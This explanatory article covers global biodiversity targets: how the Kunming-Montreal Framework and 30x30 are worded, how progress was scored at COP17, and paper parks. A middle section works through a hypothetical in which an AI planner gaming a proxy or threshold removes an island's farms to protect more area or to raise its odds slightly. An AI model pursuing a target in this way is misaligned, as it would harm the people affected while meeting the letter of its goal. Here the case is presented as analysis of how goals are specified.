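# Biodiversity targets as bounded goals: 30x30, net gain and nature positive compared with maximizing an ecological index

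## The 2022 biodiversity agreement and the question of what to aim at

A biodiversity target is an aim to conserve nature or help it recover, usually by a deadline. The best known is 30x30, the aim to conserve at least 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. Governments agreed on it in Montreal in December 2022 as one of 23 targets in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework (the Framework), a plan under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Two related pledges are net gain, under which a developer must more than make up for the nature a project destroys, and "nature positive", the aim to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030.

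All of these name a level or condition that could, in principle, be reached. A different kind of goal would be to maximize an ecological index, a single number that summarizes the state of nature. Governments face this choice when they word a treaty. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a system given an environmental task needs some statement of what counts as success.

### From Rio to Aichi

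The Convention on Biological Diversity is one of three treaties that came out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro; the other two concern climate change and desertification. Governments adopted the text in May 1992 and it entered into force in December 1993, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). It now has 196 members, which the treaty calls Parties. Its three objectives are to conserve biodiversity, to use it sustainably, and to share fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources, such as a drug developed from a wild plant. The Parties meet about every two years in a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

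The text of the Convention on Biological Diversity contains general duties but no dated targets, which came later in strategic plans. In 2010, at a meeting in Japan's Aichi prefecture, the Parties to the Convention adopted the 20 Aichi Biodiversity Targets, most of them for 2020, on matters from public awareness to the loss of natural habitats. The targets were global, and each government had to work out what they meant for its own country. In a later decision, the Parties called the list a "flexible framework" for setting national targets.

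In 2020, the Convention's secretariat reported in the fifth edition of its *Global Biodiversity Outlook* that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and had partly met six. The flexibility had let countries set national targets that often fell short of the global ones, and many countries were behind even on those.

### How the Framework fits together

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) to replace the Aichi targets. It sets out a vision for 2050 of a world "living in harmony with nature", with four goals under it for the same year. Goal A concerns nature itself: healthy and connected ecosystems, a tenfold cut in the rate and risk of extinction, abundant wild populations, and enough genetic diversity for species to adapt. Goal B covers sustainable use and what nature does for people. Goal C covers sharing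 the benefits of genetic resources. Goal D covers the money, skills and technology needed to meet the other goals, and includes closing a finance gap of $700 billion a year.

The Framework's nearer deadline, 2030, applies to its mission to "halt and reverse biodiversity loss" and to its 23 targets. The first eight targets deal with threats such as pollution and invasive species, the next five with people's use of nature, and the last ten with law, finance, business and participation.

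The drafters described the targets as "action-oriented" and the goals as "outcome-oriented". A target typically commits governments to do something by 2030, such as conserve an area or cut a subsidy, on the theory that enough of these actions will produce the outcomes by 2050. That theory may well be right, but a country could complete an action and still not see the outcome.

The global numbers also do not bind any country to a particular share. Each Party contributes "in accordance with national circumstances, priorities and capabilities", so 30x30 is a total for the planet, and each government decides how much to contribute. It writes its contribution into a national strategy and submits national targets in a common format. Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*, cite a 2025 investigation by the Guardian and Carbon Brief, the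 climate news site they write for. It found that more than half of the countries with UN biodiversity plans had not committed to 30 per cent within their own borders. The agreement allows this, so the world could miss the global target even if every country met its own.

The Parties also agreed on headline indicators, a list of measurements for governments to include in their national reports so that their efforts can be compared. Coverage is patchy so far. According to Dunne and colleagues, only five of 125 countries had submitted estimates for the indicator on pesticides in the environment when the secretariat drafted its global progress report in July 2026.

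That global report is the last step before a review. The secretariat compiles it mainly from government submissions, and the Parties use it to judge their collective progress. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global review of collective progress*, the first review is scheduled for COP17 and the second for COP19. If the Parties keep meeting every two years, the second will fall in 2030, the deadline year.

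The review deliberately carries no penalties. The Framework requires that it proceed in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner", and says only that governments "may" take the results into account when they revise their plans. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, quotes a later text requiring that the global report have "no focus on individual Parties". The group explains that developing countries cared particularly about this wording because they hold most of the world's biodiversity. A ranking of countries would presumably have hurt them most. The rule they obtained allows the Parties to conclude that the world is behind without identifying which countries are behind.

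### Halfway to 2030

The first global review took place at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Its main evidence was the report *State of Biodiversity Action*, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched on 15 October, four days before the meeting opened.

Governments had done fairly well at producing plans and reports. In August the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) counted 172 Parties with national targets, almost 90 per cent of the membership. By October nearly 60 per cent had a national strategy and more than 70 per cent had submitted a national report, though only about two-thirds had done so in time to be used in the global report.

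Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that, according to the final version, fewer than half of the national targets that Parties assessed are on track, and the world is on course to meet one of the 23 global targets. That one is Target 8, on climate change and biodiversity, which contains no number.

Even that one success calls for caution. In the July draft, according to Dunne and colleagues, each target received a score between 0 and 1 that combined governments' own accounts of their progress with an assessment based on the indicators. Only Target 8 scored above 0.75, the threshold for green. Yet the drafters also wrote that "no target presents a fully positive picture", and the same judgement appears in the final version, according to *Guterres cree que aún es posible "revertir la pérdida de biodiversidad"* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Because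 the scores rely partly on self-assessment, any error probably makes them too high.

The drafters found two gaps behind the shortfall. National targets do not add up to the global ones, and countries are behind on their national targets. Much the same gaps caused the Aichi targets to be missed. As an example of the first gap, Guterres said at the launch that current 30x30 commitments, if governments keep them, would protect only 26 per cent of land ecosystems and 12 per cent of marine ones by 2030. Progress lags most on the underlying causes of loss, such as harmful business practices and the subsidies that promote them.

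The Parties accepted the diagnosis. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) quotes the key passage of the adopted review, in which governments note "with deep concern" that without rapid acceleration the 2030 mission and targets "will not be achieved". Their response, the Yerevan Pathway, forms part of the same decision and sets no new targets. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) lists its five priorities:

- faster implementation
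- national targets that cover more of what the global ones contain
- more finance and other support
- wider involvement of governments and societies
- better monitoring and knowledge

The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's summary, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), places more emphasis on harmful subsidies and on aligning national budgets with the Framework.

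Money was the hardest subject. Developed countries had promised developing countries at least $20 billion a year by 2025 but did not deliver it. New funding announced in Yerevan totaled nearly $2 billion. Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026) reports mixed opinions of the outcome. Guido Broekhoven of the conservation group WWF saw "a step forward" in a draft of one of the main texts, while the French minister for ecological transition, Monique Barbut, called the result "not commensurate" with the crisis.

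Delegations also quarrelled over evidence. Some accused others of obstructing the approval of scientific reports, and a Swiss negotiator, speaking for dozens of countries, objected that "science is not negotiable". A milder problem had arisen with the global report over the summer. Dunne and colleagues compared the first two drafts and found that the second no longer contained references to a shortfall in finance reported by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The global report still records the $20 billion promise as a failure, according to Xinhua, but the change shows that those being assessed can influence how the results are presented. The Parties meet next in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028, two years before the 2030 deadline.

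### What to tell a machine

Suppose a conservation agency gives an AI system a task such as planning a network of reserves or dividing up a restoration budget. To rank possible plans, the system needs an *objective*, a statement of what it should bring about. A car's navigation system has a simple objective, the shortest driving time, so a driver who also wants to see the coast has to specify that.

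Nobody can directly measure harmony with nature or the state of all living things, so the agency will almost certainly have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Exam marks are a proxy for what a pupil has learnt. In conservation, the area under protection is a proxy for the security of the wildlife in it, and an ecological index is a proxy for the condition of nature as a whole.

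*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone pursues the proxy hard. For example, the number of calls that call centre staff finish in an hour may be a fair guide to who works well. If the centre starts to pay staff by that number, it becomes a worse guide, because they can raise it by hanging up on difficult callers.

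At the 2024 launch of a progress report on 30x30, a speaker warned of this danger, saying that "we must not be seduced by bare numbers". The speech, in EIN Presswire's *Progress being made on protected and conserved areas*, describes a case similar to the call centre, in which a government that designates marginal areas might gain a percentage point here or there but do very little for biodiversity.

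The agency could tell the system to raise an ecological index as far as possible, or to bring some quantity to a stated level by a stated date, as in 30x30. Under the first instruction, every further gain in the index counts in a plan's favour, however small the gain or odd the means, unless something else in the objective weighs against it. Under the second, gains beyond the stated level earn no extra reward. It is natural to expect that less pressure on the proxy will cause less distortion, and that a system with a stopping point will leave more of the world alone.

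That expectation may be wrong, or right only under some conditions. Protecting marginal areas, which the speaker mentioned, is a way of gaming a target, so bounded targets are still subject to Goodhart's law. If people set the target at the wrong level, a system that meets it exactly will still have done the wrong thing. Whether a capable AI system would be safer with a threshold than with an index to maximize is therefore an open question, and answering it requires evidence from ecology and conservation planning as well as AI research.

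The Framework is useful evidence, but its drafters wrote it for governments, not machines. A minister reads 30x30 alongside 22 other targets and a long list of considerations about human rights and the consent of Indigenous peoples, and answers to courts, a finance ministry and voters. Much of what stops the minister from meeting the target in an absurd way is not in the number itself, so a planning program given only the number would lack those constraints. A modern language model might infer many of them, but its designers could not assume that it would.

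Another difference is that governments have missed their biodiversity targets mostly by doing too little, whereas the fear about a capable system is that it would take the literal wording of a target much too far. The Yerevan findings are therefore weak evidence about what happens when something pursues a threshold as hard as it can. There is more to learn from how negotiators worded the targets and how governments and developers have managed to meet such goals on paper.

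## What makes a goal bounded

A goal is *open-ended* if it is to raise an index as far as possible, and *bounded* if it is to reach a stated level. The distinction is less clear in practice because people can limit several things about a task besides the amount, and the Framework's negotiators limited only some of them.

### Amount, time, means and effort

A limit on the amount can be a floor (a minimum to reach), a ceiling (a maximum not to exceed) or a band, which has both. Someone who keeps tropical fish has to keep the water temperature within a band, since the water can be too cold or too warm. Most of the numbers in the Framework are floors.

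A deadline bounds a goal in time. The Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that governments should start the actions in all 23 targets immediately and complete them by 2030. A deadline sets when progress is measured but doesn't govern what happens afterwards. A government that created a reserve in 2029 and opened it to mining in 2032 could still count that reserve towards its 2030 target.

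Limits on means rule out certain ways of reaching the amount, and the negotiators included many of them. Governments have to respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities when conserving 30 per cent of land and sea. They have to consider food security when cutting the risk from pesticides, and should reform harmful subsidies in a "proportionate, just, fair, effective and equitable way". These conditions contain no numbers, so people can more easily dispute whether a government has met them.

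A goal can also limit the effort put into finding a better option. A tenant who takes the first affordable flat near work, without viewing the rest, is *satisficing*, or choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. Some philosophers defend satisficing as an ethical view, and some AI researchers have tried to design agents that do it. The Framework sets no such limit. Governments hardly need one, since officials run out of time and money long before they run out of possible plans, but those constraints are weaker for a planning program that can compare a million maps overnight.

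### An island with three plans

Suppose an agency wants to protect nature on an island of 100 square kilometres and has three plans to choose from:

- Plan A protects 30 square kilometres for certain.
- Plan B protects 55 with probability 0.9, but if a land deal falls through it protects only 20.
- Plan C protects 90 for certain, by removing the island's farms.

Let *I* be the area protected at the deadline and *t* the threshold, here 30. E[*I*] is the expected value of *I*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For plan B it is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 20 = 51.5. The expression min(*I*, *t*) is the smaller of the two, so any area above 30 counts as 30. P is a probability, *V* is something else the agency cares about, such as farm income, and *u* is an upper limit, here 60.

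| Objective | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | maximize E[*I*] | 30 | 51.5 | 90 | C |
| As much as possible up to the threshold | maximize E[min(*I*, *t*)] | 30 | 29 | 30 | A or C |
| Best chance of reaching the threshold | maximize P(*I* ≥ *t*) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | A or C |
| Something else, subject to the threshold | maximize E[*V*] subject to *I* ≥ *t* | allowed | ruled out | allowed | depends on *V* |
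| Stay within a band | keep *t* ≤ *I* ≤ *u* | inside | may miss | outside | A |

A planner who maximizes expected area chooses plan C, which removes the farms, because its expected area of 90 is the largest. A planner with a floor of 30 rejects plan B, which has a one in ten chance of ending at 20, but is indifferent between A and C because this planner places no value on area beyond 30 or on the farms. This planner has no reason to prefer plan C, but also no reason to avoid removing the farms.

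Even a small risk breaks that tie. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a court will strike 10 square kilometres off whichever plan the agency adopts. Plan A now has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 30 square kilometres, while plan C would still have 80 left after losing the case. A planner who wants the best chance of reaching the threshold will therefore choose plan C over plan A, removing every farm on the island to raise that chance by one percentage point. A plan that protected 40 square kilometres by agreement would be just as secure, but the planner would have no reason to prefer it to plan C.

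The two formulas for a floor can also lead to different choices. Suppose A and C become impossible, and the agency must choose between plan B and a new plan D, which protects 29.5 square kilometres for certain. A planner who counts area up to the threshold chooses D, since 29.5 is more than plan B's 29. A planner who cares only about the chance of reaching 30 chooses B, because D cannot reach it. This planner values 29.5 no more than zero, so a gamble looks attractive whenever the safe option falls slightly short. Newspapers that report 30x30 as met or missed use much the same standard, although the island's wildlife would presumably gain almost as much from 29.5 as from 30.

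If the threshold is a condition on pursuing some other aim, *V*, the planner's choice depends on *V*. The planner chooses A if *V* is farm income, but probably removes the farms after all if *V* is the carbon stored in regrowing forest. The formula also allows only plans that are certain to reach the threshold, and real plans rarely are. If an agency accepted a 90 per cent chance of reaching 30, plan B would be eligible again, so somebody has to choose a level of confidence as well as a threshold.

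Only the band excludes plan C outright, but it does so crudely. Plan C is harmful because it removes the farms, and there may be nothing wrong with protecting 90 square kilometres. A ceiling of 60 would block that even if every farmer wanted to sell and let the forest return. It would also permit a plan that protected 45 square kilometres by evicting half the farmers. A rule against eviction fits the harm much better, but only because somebody thought of eviction in advance. If a planner found an equally harmful way to reach 90 that no rule mentioned, the ceiling would still exclude it, so the agency has some reason to want both the ceiling and the rule.

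### Sorting the 23 targets

The Framework's targets take several of these forms. In the table below, a numerical target contains an amount, a directional target contains a verb such as "minimize" or a condition such as "sustainable", and a procedural target mainly concerns laws, institutions, information or participation. A few placements are judgement calls. The scores come from the July 2026 draft of the global report, as given in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026).

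| Kind | Target | Main wording | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 2. Restoration | "at least 30 per cent" of degraded areas | 0.50 |
| Numerical | 3. Conserving land and sea | "at least 30 per cent" | 0.38 |
| Numerical | 6. Invasive species | new arrivals down "by at least 50 per cent" | 0.33 |
| Numerical | 7. Pollution | excess nutrients and pesticide risk down "by at least half" | 0.38 |
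| Numerical | 18. Harmful subsidies | down "by at least $500 billion per year" | 0.17 |
| Numerical | 19. Finance | "at least $200 billion per year" | 0.13 |
| Partly numerical | 16. Consumption | "halving global food waste", "significantly reducing overconsumption" | 0.38 |
| Near zero | 1. Planning of land and sea use | loss of important areas "close to zero" | 0.25 |
| Directional | 4. Species | actions "to halt" extinctions | 0.25 |
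| Directional | 5. Harvest and trade | "sustainable, safe and legal" | 0.67 |
| Directional | 8. Climate change | "minimize the impact" | 0.75 |
| Directional | 9. Use of wild species | "sustainable" | 0.42 |
| Directional | 10. Farming, fisheries and forestry | "managed sustainably" | 0.50 |
| Directional | 11. What nature does for people | "restore, maintain and enhance" | 0.50 |
| Directional | 12. Urban green space | "significantly increase" | 0.25 |
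| Procedural | 13. Genetic resources | "effective" measures for sharing benefits | 0.38 |
| Procedural | 14. Biodiversity in public policy | "full integration" | 0.25 |
| Procedural | 15. Business | measures to "encourage and enable" disclosure | 0.25 |
| Procedural | 17. Biosafety | "establish" and "implement" measures | 0.25 |
| Procedural | 20. Skills and technology | "strengthen" capacity | 0.38 |
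| Procedural | 21. Knowledge | "best available data" within reach of decision makers | 0.63 |
| Procedural | 22. Participation | "full, equitable" representation | 0.25 |
| Procedural | 23. Gender | "ensure gender equality" | 0.13 |

All six of the fully numerical targets contain the words "at least", which set a minimum but no maximum. A country that conserved 30 per cent of its land would meet the number in Target 3, and so would one that conserved 95 per cent, just as plans A and C both meet the minimum on the island. The obstacles to conserving 95 per cent come from other parts of the text, including the conditions on rights in Target 3 itself and the concern for food security in Target 10, and from farmers and voters.

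A target that sets a minimum reduction also sets a maximum for the harm that remains. If nutrient losses must fall by at least half, no more than half of the earlier amount may still escape. However, Targets 6 and 7 do not specify a starting year, so a government that could measure from an unusually bad year would begin with part of the reduction already made. Under Target 7, pollution should also fall to "levels that are not harmful", which is a second limit, but one without a number. Halving a pollutant might leave it well above a harmless level in one river and cut it further than necessary in another.

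A percentage target needs a defined total as well as a starting point. Under Target 2, governments should have 30 per cent of their degraded areas under restoration, so a country that counts 1,000 square kilometres as degraded has to have 300 under restoration, but only 150 if it counts 500. According to the July summary, governments define degradation inconsistently, which makes progress hard to monitor and must also make the target easier for some countries than for others.

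Target 1 shows that a bound can make no difference. Governments should bring "all areas" under suitable planning or management, so a planner who aimed for the target would do the same as one who maximized the share of land under such planning. Governments should also bring the loss of important areas "close to zero", which permits slightly more loss than minimizing it would, depending on how people interpret "close". Target 4 is to halt human-caused extinctions entirely, but it applies only to "known threatened species", so the extinction of an undescribed insect would not count against it.

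The directional wording is less bounded than its modest tone suggests. Taken literally, minimizing the impact of climate change on biodiversity means reducing it as far as possible, regardless of other priorities, which is as open-ended as maximizing an index. In practice, ministers read Target 8 as an instruction to take reasonable steps and stop when other priorities become more pressing. Target 6 gives them even more latitude because it lets governments "eliminate, minimize, reduce and or mitigate" the impacts of invasive species, and reducing an impact is much easier than eliminating it.

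Goal A, the 2050 goal for nature itself, mixes several of these forms. Its tenfold cut in the extinction rate has a definite size, although the goal names no baseline. If 20 species had died out over some earlier period, the limit for a period of the same length would be two. Populations of native wild species should rise to "healthy and resilient levels", which is closer to a band, since a wood can have too few deer or so many that they eat all the saplings. To check that part of the goal, someone would first have to decide what level is healthy for each species, but it describes what people want better than an instruction to maximize the number of wild animals would.

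### How the drafters scored progress

For the July draft, the Convention's secretariat calculated four percentages for each target. Coverage is the share of Parties whose national targets at least partly address half or more of the global target's elements. Self-assessment is the share of national targets that governments describe as on track or achieved. The indicator percentage summarizes the measurements and policy questionnaires in national reports. The fourth percentage is the share of Parties that sent any quantitative data, and it does not count toward the overall score.

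The overall score gives half its weight to self-assessment "relative to coverage" and half to the indicators. The drafters left the full arithmetic to a separate methods paper, but one formula reproduces all 23 scores:

overall score = ½ × (coverage × self-assessment) + ½ × indicators

The formula uses the indicator percentage as a fraction, so 50 per cent is 0.5, and uses grades for coverage and self-assessment. The drafters divided the range between the lowest and highest target into thirds. The formula fits if a percentage in the top third counts as 1, one in the middle third as ½ and one in the bottom third as 0.

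Multiplying the two grades has some odd effects. Governments rated 46 per cent of their national targets under Target 20 as on track or achieved, one of the better results, but coverage was in the bottom third, so the self-assessment added nothing to the score. Target 4 had the widest coverage, at 70 per cent, but scored only 0.25 because its indicator percentage was zero. The grades are also relative, so a place in the top third means only that a target did well compared with the other 22. Even the highest self-assessment was only 50 per cent.

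Target 8 was the only target in the top third for both coverage (62 per cent) and self-assessment (43 per cent). Its indicator percentage was 50, lower than that of five other targets. Together these figures give exactly 0.75, the threshold for green.

A difference of one percentage point in self-assessment could have changed this result, because the top third began just above 42 per cent. Target 8 had 43 per cent. With 42, it would have scored 0.50, level with Targets 2, 10 and 11. Target 5, on the harvest and trade of wild species, had 42 per cent. One more point would have raised its score from 0.67 to about 0.92, well above that of Target 8, because its indicator percentage was 83.

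There is little evidence on Target 8. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026), only 32 Parties had supplied quantitative indicators for it. Of those indicators, 42 per cent showed positive trends and 16 per cent negative ones. In a questionnaire about their policies, 24 per cent of Parties scored highly and 2 per cent reported full implementation. Only 32 per cent had national targets that covered ocean acidification, which is part of the global target. In August, negotiators working on the decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2026) listed Target 8 among the seven targets with the least quantitative data.

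The drafters also changed their wording. In June they wrote that implementation of Target 8 "remains insufficient to achieve the target", and that the target had no quantitative elements "to provide a metric for assessment". In the July summary, they wrote that data gaps, limited means and poor coordination were holding implementation back. Journalists disagreed about the final version. Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins* states that the world is not on track to meet any of the 23 targets, whereas Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* makes an exception of Target 8. A green score in July does not settle this disagreement, because the formula does not measure whether the world will reach a target by 2030.

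The lack of a number may still have helped some targets get into national plans, because a direction is easier to copy than an amount. Governments assess themselves against their national targets, so when the global target gives only a direction, each government decides how far it has to go. Dunne and colleagues report that half of countries had national targets for eliminating, phasing out or reforming subsidies and other incentives that harm nature, but only 27 per cent addressed the $500 billion reduction and only 5 per cent set their own numerical target. The six targets with the best coverage in the July draft all lack numbers.

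Numbers also make failure easier to see. Dunne and colleagues note that countries reported raising $186.4 billion for biodiversity over four years, whereas Target 19 calls for at least $200 billion every year. Not every country reported, so the real total is presumably higher, but missing reports seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Target 8 has no figure that would allow a similar comparison.

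However, the targets' subject matter explains their scores at least as much as their wording does. Governments generally covered conservation and the use of wild species better than finance, subsidies and consumption, and many already had plans for climate change. Almost all Parties told the secretariat that their biodiversity strategies included action on the effects of climate change. The seven targets with numbers average 0.32 and the fifteen directional and procedural ones average 0.39, but without Targets 18 and 19, the two about money, the targets with numbers also average 0.39. Target 23, on gender equality, has no number and shares the lowest score with Target 19.

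## Protecting 30 per cent by 2030

Target 3 of the Framework is a single sentence of just over a hundred words, but most people have heard only the words "at least 30 per cent". In the rest, governments agreed which places to conserve, how well to look after them and whose rights to respect, so a government could conserve 30 per cent of its land and still fail to meet the target.

Under the Aichi targets, governments aimed to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. They met the land target on time, according to Protected Planet (2024), the first official assessment of progress on Target 3. But Immerzeel, Kok and colleagues (2026) note in *From global ambition to national commitments* that governments often put area ahead of quality in those years. When negotiators raised the figure to 30 per cent, they also tightened the conditions. Areas must now be "effectively conserved"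 as well as managed, so results for wildlife matter, and the target now refers to communities' rights.

### One number and many conditions

The area figures below date from August 2026 and the management figures from January 2026. The others come from the 2024 assessment.

| Condition | Number in the target | A main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | at least 30 per cent | share of the world inside protected and conserved areas | 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters, 10.03 per cent of sea |
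| Importance for biodiversity | none | average share of each Key Biodiversity Area inside them | 48 per cent |
| Importance for ecosystem services | none | no agreed measure; a trial analysis covered land | under 20 per cent of the most important land |
| Effective management | none | share of the world in areas with an effectiveness assessment | 5.23 per cent of land, 1.92 per cent of sea |
| Representation | none | share of ecoregions with more than 30 per cent protection | 29 per cent on land, about 25 per cent at sea |
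| Connection | none | share of land both protected and connected | 8.52 per cent; no measure for the sea |
| Equitable governance | none | share of area with a governance assessment | 0.22 per cent on land, 0.001 per cent at sea |
| Indigenous territories and rights | none | share of protected and conserved area that Indigenous peoples and local communities govern | 3.95 per cent |

A Key Biodiversity Area is a site that meets a common set of scientific criteria for importance to the survival of biodiversity worldwide. An ecoregion is an area of land or water with its own distinctive mix of species and habitats. Governments also agreed to fit their protected areas into the wider landscape and to allow uses such as fishing or grazing only where they are consistent with conservation.

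Only the first row contains a number that a government can hit or miss, and governments also measure it best. *Protected and conserved area effectiveness* (Klimmek, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) explains that area is the headline indicator, which the Convention asks every Party to report. Effectiveness is an optional breakdown of that indicator.

National plans also emphasize numbers. Immerzeel and colleagues used a language model to sort the national targets that 135 Parties had submitted under Target 3. The targets of 78 per cent of Parties included some kind of number, but only 58 per cent of Parties mentioned effective management or equitable governance, 57 per cent mentioned areas of particular importance for biodiversity, and 33 per cent mentioned respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

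Some of the other conditions would be hard to quantify. For connection, Protected Planet offers several measures. By one, 8.52 per cent of the world's land is both protected and connected. By a second, which counts any area within 10 kilometres of another as connected, 29 per cent of protected and conserved areas are connected. By a third, the average protected square kilometre on land is 71 per cent connected to its surroundings, but this measure includes intact vegetation that nobody has protected. All three describe the same network, so a government that wanted to look good could choose the most flattering one.

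Representation is easier to handle because one of its measures, the geometric mean of the shares protected in each type of environment, is low when any type is neglected. If a country has two environments of equal size and protects 39 per cent of one and 1 per cent of the other, the ordinary average is 20 per cent, but the geometric mean is the square root of 39 × 1, or about 6 per cent. Worldwide in 2024, the two figures were 17.58 and 10 per cent, so governments had protected some environments far more than others.

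### What governments can count

Governments can count two kinds of place towards the 30 per cent. The first is protected areas, which the Convention defines as places designated, or regulated and managed, "to achieve specific conservation objectives". They include national parks, areas under customary law and reserves run by conservation groups. Fishing, forestry or farming may continue in some of them, but under guidance from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), nature has to take priority when it conflicts with another aim.

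The other kind is the "other effective area-based conservation measure" (OECM). Its main purpose can be something other than conservation, such as protecting a city's water supply, as long as its management achieves "positive and sustained long-term outcomes" for biodiversity. This test is stricter on paper than the one for protected areas, which qualify by their objectives rather than their results, but hardly anyone checks whether OECMs meet it. Of the thousands of OECMs on record, only six had an effectiveness assessment in the global database in January 2026, according to Klimmek and colleagues.

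Three landowning tribes in the Cook Islands have looked after the 1.55 square kilometres of forest in the Takitumu Conservation Area since 1996, mainly to protect the kākerōri, a flycatcher found only in those islands. The government recognized the area as an OECM in May 2024, after a review and a formal consent process. The area is a good example of conservation, and the label may help the tribes defend it. But the forest was just as well conserved the day before recognition, so the resulting increase in the world's protected area gave no new information about the state of the bird.

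Governments supply most of the data. The managers of the global database ask them to follow the standard definitions, and unreported areas don't count toward the total. The total can therefore rise because a government creates a reserve, recognizes an existing one or reports one it had previously left out.

### How far the number has got

Protected and conserved areas cover 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters and 10.03 per cent of the sea, according to the latest figures in Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. OECMs account for 1.09 percentage points of the land figure and 0.22 of the sea figure. IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) reports that marine coverage passed 10 per cent only in April 2026, six years after the Aichi deadline.

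In the two years to August 2026, the share counted towards the target rose by 0.87 percentage points on land and 1.59 at sea. To reach 30 per cent by the end of 2030, governments would have to add area about six times as fast in both.

The 30 per cent target is particularly difficult to meet at sea because about 61 per cent of the ocean lies outside any country's waters. Only 1.66 per cent of these high seas was protected in April. If that share stayed the same, governments would have to protect roughly three-quarters of all national waters to bring the whole ocean to 30 per cent. Countries can create protected areas on the high seas together under the High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026. These areas could be very large, since the only ten that existed in 2024 were on average about the size of Poland.

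Large protected areas make it easier to raise the percentage protected. In 2024 the average protected area at sea was about 20 times the size of the average one on land, and a few very large ones accounted for much of the growth between 2010 and 2020. Protecting one remote stretch of ocean can add more to the world total than hundreds of small woodland reserves, although the reserves might contain more threatened species.

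### What the pledges add up to

Estimates circulating this year differ on what share of land national pledges would protect by 2030. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* gives the global review's figure as roughly 23 per cent, while Immerzeel and colleagues at the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency estimate 27.5 per cent. António Guterres gave a figure of 26 per cent at the launch of the final report in October.

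Timing is probably the main explanation. Immerzeel and colleagues calculated a total of 23.3 per cent, close to the review's figure, from the targets that governments had filed by 1 December 2025. They got 27.5 per cent when they repeated the calculation with targets filed by 1 April 2026, after 22 countries had supplied more data.

However, new pledges can't account for the whole increase. Immerzeel and colleagues break the totals down into four regions, and no region's figure rose by more than 2 percentage points between the two dates, so the world average can't have risen by 4.2 points. The earlier total may contain a mistake, or the method may have changed. If the earlier regional figures are right, pledges in December already came to more than 23 per cent, and the lower estimate was too pessimistic.

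Both estimates leave out Antarctica and the United States, which is not a Party. They assume that countries without a numerical pledge will stay at their 2020 level, which is probably too cautious, and that every country with one will meet it by 2030, which is surely too hopeful. To meet the pledges, governments would have to add 11.8 percentage points in a decade, compared with the 2.3 they added in the previous decade.

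Pledges also differ widely by region. They come to 39 per cent of land in the Americas, compared with 16.2 per cent in Europe and Central Asia, where countries have promised less than one percentage point of growth since 2020. Such differences can be reasonable, since some regions have more intact nature left than others. Still, nearly half the Parties with a national target under Target 3 chose 30 per cent, and only 6 per cent chose more. The Framework left them free to pick another figure, so many seem to have copied the global number without working out what their own ecosystems needed.

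### Who checks the reserves

A reserve with no staff, budget or plan counts towards the 30 per cent as much as a well-run one. Conservationists call such places paper parks. Finding out how common they are requires assessing how well each area works, and a global database records which areas have been assessed.

By January 2026 the database contained assessments for 21,902 areas, or 6.7 per cent of those on record. Klimmek and colleagues give the area assessed as 5.23 per cent on land and 1.92 per cent at sea. Their wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all land and sea or only of the protected part.

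The new figures are almost certainly shares of all the world's land and ocean. IUCN and Protected Planet both describe the equivalent figures in the 2024 assessment, 4.78 and 1.26 per cent, that way. If the new figures were shares of protected area only, the amount of land assessed would have fallen by about four-fifths in under two years, even though the number of assessed areas rose. If they are global shares, managers or outside experts have assessed a little over a quarter of protected land and about a fifth of protected sea.

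A site can also be assessed and do badly. Until recently the database recorded that an assessment had taken place but not what it found. Since 2025 its managers have added optional questions, including whether the site has enough staff and a sufficient budget, and whether its wildlife has held steady or improved. They encourage evidence for the answers but don't require it. Some authorities were reluctant to share such information in the past because they feared it might affect their funding, and the new questions won't remove that fear.

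At sea, a more direct check is to look at what people may do in each area. In 2024, 8.4 per cent of the ocean was officially counted as protected, but Protected Planet found that only 2.8 per cent was in fully or highly protected areas, which allow little or no fishing or other extraction. Light protection may suit some places, and the target permits sustainable use, but a reader who sees "protected" on a map would probably expect stricter limits.

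The July draft of the global report shows the same gap between the size of the network and its quality. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments rated half of their national targets under Target 3 as on track or achieved, the best self-assessment for any of the 23 targets. Target 3 scored only 25 per cent on the indicators, and just one target scored lower. Sixty-five per cent of Parties had submitted data, so a lack of data does not explain the low score.

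Target 3's overall score of 0.38 was as fragile as Target 8's. Its coverage of 48 per cent barely placed it in the middle third, and coverage one percentage point lower would have cut the score to about 0.13, level with the two lowest targets.

### Reserves where nobody wanted the land

The easiest land to protect is land that nobody wants to farm, log or build on. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff's *High and Far* (2009) compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries. In most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and further from roads and cities, so people were less likely to clear it even without protection. The bias was stronger in the more strictly protected areas.

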